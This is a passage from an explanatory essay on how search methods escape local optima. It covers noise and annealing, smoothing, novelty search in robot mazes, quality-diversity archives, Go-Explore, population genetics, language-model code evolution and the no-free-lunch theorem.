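where Δ is the climb out of the worst trap the run may fall into. The quantity ησ²/2 has the same role as the temperature in annealing.

For the two-peak landscape, with σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives about 60,000 steps to leave the lower peak. Halving the step size squares the number, to over 3 billion. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They still show why a run that shrinks its step size early can stay on the lower peak.

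Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on a loss with two adjustable quantities and three minima. They started runs near the middle minimum, with the global minimum on one side and a false minimum on the other. Some runs went straight to the global minimum, but others first fell into the false one and had to climb out. The time needed to escape the false minimum therefore determined the average time to reach the global one, even though the false minimum wasn't on the direct route. Across 500 runs at each step size, the average time grew exponentially with 1/η, as predicted.

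A noisy estimate of the slope can be enough to get a search out of a local optimum, even in a system that never samples a batch. The tutorial *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) reports that SPSA, which perturbs all the parameters at once as Minsky's units do, eventually converges to a global minimum under suitable conditions. The noise comes from the error in its slope estimates. Like Hajek's theorem, this result guarantees convergence only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

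Noise doesn't always help a network. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a small Transformer with about 600,000 weights to match each string of characters with one of several targets. An extra symbol showed which target was right. The network first learned to ignore the symbol and spread its guesses evenly over the possible targets. The loss then stayed level for thousands of steps before it fell suddenly.

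During this plateau the network was near a saddle. The loss curved slightly downward in one direction, with a curvature of about 0.005, compared with about 2.8 in the direction of strongest upward curvature. Raising the step size sevenfold, which also increases the noise, made the plateau 3.6 times as long. Batches of 32 examples, which give noisier gradients, needed 1.8 times as much data as batches of 128, though batches of 512 also needed slightly more than batches of 128.

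Sahasrabudhe suggests that the noise pushed the network mostly along the steep directions and hardly at all along the shallow way out. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and a larger step size affects more than just the noise. Still, they are a reason not to treat gradient noise as a temperature that is equal in all directions. Du and colleagues proved that random changes of equal size in all directions are effective at saddles, but the noise from batches is generally stronger in some directions than in others.

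### Blurring the landscape

Another remedy is to replace the score at each point with an average over the points around it, which fills in narrow valleys. Graduated optimisation first averages over a wide area and climbs to the peak of the smoothed scores. It then shrinks the area in stages, starting each climb where the last one ended.

We can do this exactly for the two-peak landscape. If we average f over normally distributed shifts with standard deviation s, we get

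−x⁴ + (2 − 6s²)x² + 0.5x + a constant.

The term in x² creates the two peaks, and it disappears when s² = 1/3, or s ≈ 0.58. The blurred landscape then has a single peak, at x = 0.5, and a climber reaches it from any start, including −0.5. As the blur shrinks, the peak moves to 0.66 at s = 0.5, 0.93 at s = 0.3, and 1.06, the global optimum, at s = 0.

For this to work in general, the climber must solve the most blurred problem, and the peak at each stage must lie in the right basin of the next. The second condition fails when the best peak is narrow. For example, suppose one bell-shaped hill at x = 0 has height 1 and width 1, and another at x = 5 has height 2 and width 0.1. After a blur with s = 1, the wide hill is 0.71 high and the narrow one only 0.20. A heavier blur merges them into one hill with its peak between 0 and 1. As the blur shrinks, the climber follows this peak back to 0 and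 ends at half the maximum height.

A system with many adjustable quantities can't calculate the average exactly and has to estimate it from samples. The jittering unit described earlier already does this. If its jitter is normally distributed, the average of jitter times score gives the slope of the blurred landscape, so starting with a large jitter and reducing it later amounts to graduated optimisation.

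Robini and Reissman combine the idea with annealing by making the score more detailed as the temperature falls. They prove that such a search can come arbitrarily close to the best convergence rate of ordinary annealing. The proof places very weak conditions on the simplified scores, so it doesn't show that any particular choice of them saves time.

### Rewarding novelty

Reward shaping adds a slope that leads towards the goal, whereas novelty search removes the goal from the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm varied the networks and bred from those with the highest scores.

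The usual score is how close the robot ends up to the goal. The hard maze makes this score misleading because some dead ends are close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. A robot in one of these dead ends scores well, and small changes to its network make it score worse.

Novelty search scores a robot by how far its behaviour is from the behaviours already seen. If μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries, the novelty of x is

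ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is where it stops, and dist is the squared distance between two stopping places. A robot that stops 1 unit from each of its nearest neighbours in a crowded dead end scores 1, while one that stops 10 units from every earlier robot scores 100, even if it is further from the goal. Once robots have filled the dead end, only those that stop elsewhere score highly.

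Each method had up to 250,000 trials per run.

| Score | Easier maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average to solve the easier maze, compared with about 56,000 for the ordinary score. On the hard maze, selecting by the ordinary score worked no better than selecting by random numbers. In a separate test, novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for distance.

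Lehman and Stanley tested whether a search for novelty gets lost when there are too many ways to be new. They first recorded the robot's position 200 times during each trial, so that a behaviour consisted of 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently and was not significantly slower. Then they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search now solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score solved it in 2 of 100.

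The objection is therefore right about the open maze, where a robot can always reach a new place by stopping somewhere else outside. In the closed maze, a robot soon has to learn to get around walls to reach anywhere new. The 400 numbers did little harm because the walls still limited where the robots could go. Lehman and Stanley also point out that their algorithm started with small networks and added connections gradually, so it tried simple behaviours before erratic ones.

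The designer still has to choose what counts as a behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Under that measure, a robot in a dead end counts the same as one halfway along the true route if both are equally far from the goal.

### Keeping an archive

Quality-diversity methods search for both novelty and high scores. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program stores the best solution found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly, and keeps the result if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

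When an archive sorts solutions into cells by their behavior, each solution competes only with others in its cell, so a robot halfway along the true route doesn't have to outscore one in a dead end. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe behavior. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. If the features don't separate useful intermediate steps from dead ends, the archive discards the intermediate steps, as an ordinary hill climber would.

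Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains an agent on reward and keeps an archive of the situations the agent has reached. The agent returns to one of them and explores from there. Suppose it must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt. If it always starts from the beginning and acts at random, it succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. If it can return to the furthest point reached, each choice takes two attempts on average, or 40 for all 20.

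The method did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must do many things correctly before earning any points. In its simplest form, it needs a simulator that can restore a saved situation and a second stage of training to turn the route it finds into a policy that handles randomness. It also needs a way to recognise progress, such as the player reaching a new room. The 20-switch lock shows no sign of progress, even when 19 switches are right.

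### Many searchers at once

A population can cross a valley that would stop a single climber, because most of its members stay on the peak while a few are in the valley. Suppose mutation A lowers an organism's fitness by 10%, but A and B together raise it by 5%. Each mutation occurs once in 100,000 births, and a million organisms are born each generation.

About ten new A mutants appear in each generation, and selection removes a tenth of those already present, so their number settles at about 100. One in 100,000 of their offspring also acquires B, so a double mutant appears about once every 1,000 generations. Most new mutants die out by chance, and by a standard result in population genetics, a double mutant with a 5% advantage has about a 10% chance of taking over. The population therefore crosses the valley in roughly 10,000 generations, although A without B never becomes common.

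A population a hundred times as large would take about 100 generations to cross the valley. If the valley is one mutation wider, and organisms at that added stage also have a 10% disadvantage, crossing takes about 10,000 times as long.

Small populations can also cross valleys by chance, because when few organisms reproduce, a harmful mutation can spread to every member. Under Kimura's formula, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 10% has about a 3% chance of taking over a population of 10. In a population of 100, the chance is less than one in a billion. Small size acts like high temperature and has the same drawback, since good mutations can also be lost by chance.

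### Language models that propose the changes

Most random changes to a computer program break it. A language model can propose changes that a programmer might try, so the search has better candidates for its next step. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a store of programs, shows some of them to language models, asks for improved versions and scores the results automatically. GEPA, also from 2025, searches over the instructions given to a model. A language model reads a record of what went wrong and rewrites the instructions, and GEPA keeps any version that does best on at least one example, even if its average score is low.

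Most of these systems try to keep their stored solutions varied, but their gains could come from this variety or from the sheer number of attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same kind and tests its parts by removing them one at a time, on the task of packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Always building on the best program gave quick gains and then an early plateau, while choosing among good programs with weighted probabilities kept producing gains. Random choice did worst. Rejecting programs that nearly duplicated earlier ones also helped a lot.

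*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares whole code-evolution systems with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best, which amounts to random restarts. The other generates programs in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. The table gives the number of tasks on which each simple method did at least as well as the code-evolution system.

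| Tasks | Specialised system | Limit for each method | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The two sets of results are compatible, because varied parents can help within ShinkaEvolve even if the whole system gains little over simpler sampling on the same budget. The comparison is also limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve reported a far better result on one of the nine problems, 593 against at most 438 for the three methods compared, but probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

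Changing the set of possible solutions made more difference than changing the search. For one mathematical bound, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain almost 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with an expert's advice in its instructions, and in one of three without it.

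*CodeEvolve* (2025) also suggests that different language models can find similar solutions once the moves and the problem are well chosen. This open system beat AlphaEvolve's best reported result on a circle-packing task with several models, without being adjusted for each one.

More attempts can also do harm when the scores are noisy, because the highest score may be due to luck. Gideoni and colleagues used search systems to design ways of combining language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The winning designs lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new problems, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the best designs on more questions before choosing one mostly fixed this.

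### Why no remedy works everywhere

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997. It covers a finite set of states, a finite set of possible heights, and every landscape f that gives each state one of those heights. Take any two search methods, a and b, that never test the same state twice. For any number of tests m and any list h of m heights,

sum over all f of P(h | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(h | f, m, b),

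where P is the probability that the method sees exactly the heights in h, in that order. Averaged over all landscapes, every method therefore finds equally good states after the same number of tests.

Three states with heights of 0 or 1 can form eight landscapes. For any two different states, at least one has height 1 in six of the eight. If all eight landscapes are equally likely, every method that tests two different states has a 75% chance of finding a 1, whether it goes uphill or deliberately downhill. This is because the heights seen so far give no information about the next one.

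The theorem averages over all possible landscapes, and almost all of them have no pattern, so some methods may still be better than others on the problems people want to solve. With 20 switches and heights of 0 or 1, there are 2^1,048,576 landscapes, and computer programs of up to 1,000 bits could generate fewer than 2^1,001 of them. The theorem also counts only tests of new states and leaves out the computing time a method needs to choose its next test.

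Later work showed that all search methods perform equally well on average over a smaller collection of landscapes exactly when shuffling the heights among the states always gives another landscape in the collection. The 20-switch locks, one for each possible combination, form such a collection, so on average no method beats trying the combinations in an arbitrary order. Measured fitness landscapes are different, since shuffling the heights for the three *E. coli* regulators made high peaks harder to reach.

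A remedy can therefore do better than blind search only if the landscape has some structure that the remedy exploits.

| Remedy | What the landscape must be like |
|---|---|
| Random restarts | The best basin contains a fair share of the starting points |
| Annealing and gradient noise | Valleys are shallow compared with the gain beyond them, and the noise pushes towards the way out |
| Blurring | The best peak is broad, or stands on ground that is high overall |
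| Novelty search | There are few easy ways to be new |
| Archives | The chosen features separate useful intermediate steps from dead ends |
| Large populations | Valleys are only one or two mutations wide |
| Language-model proposals | The changes that the model considers plausible often lead somewhere better |
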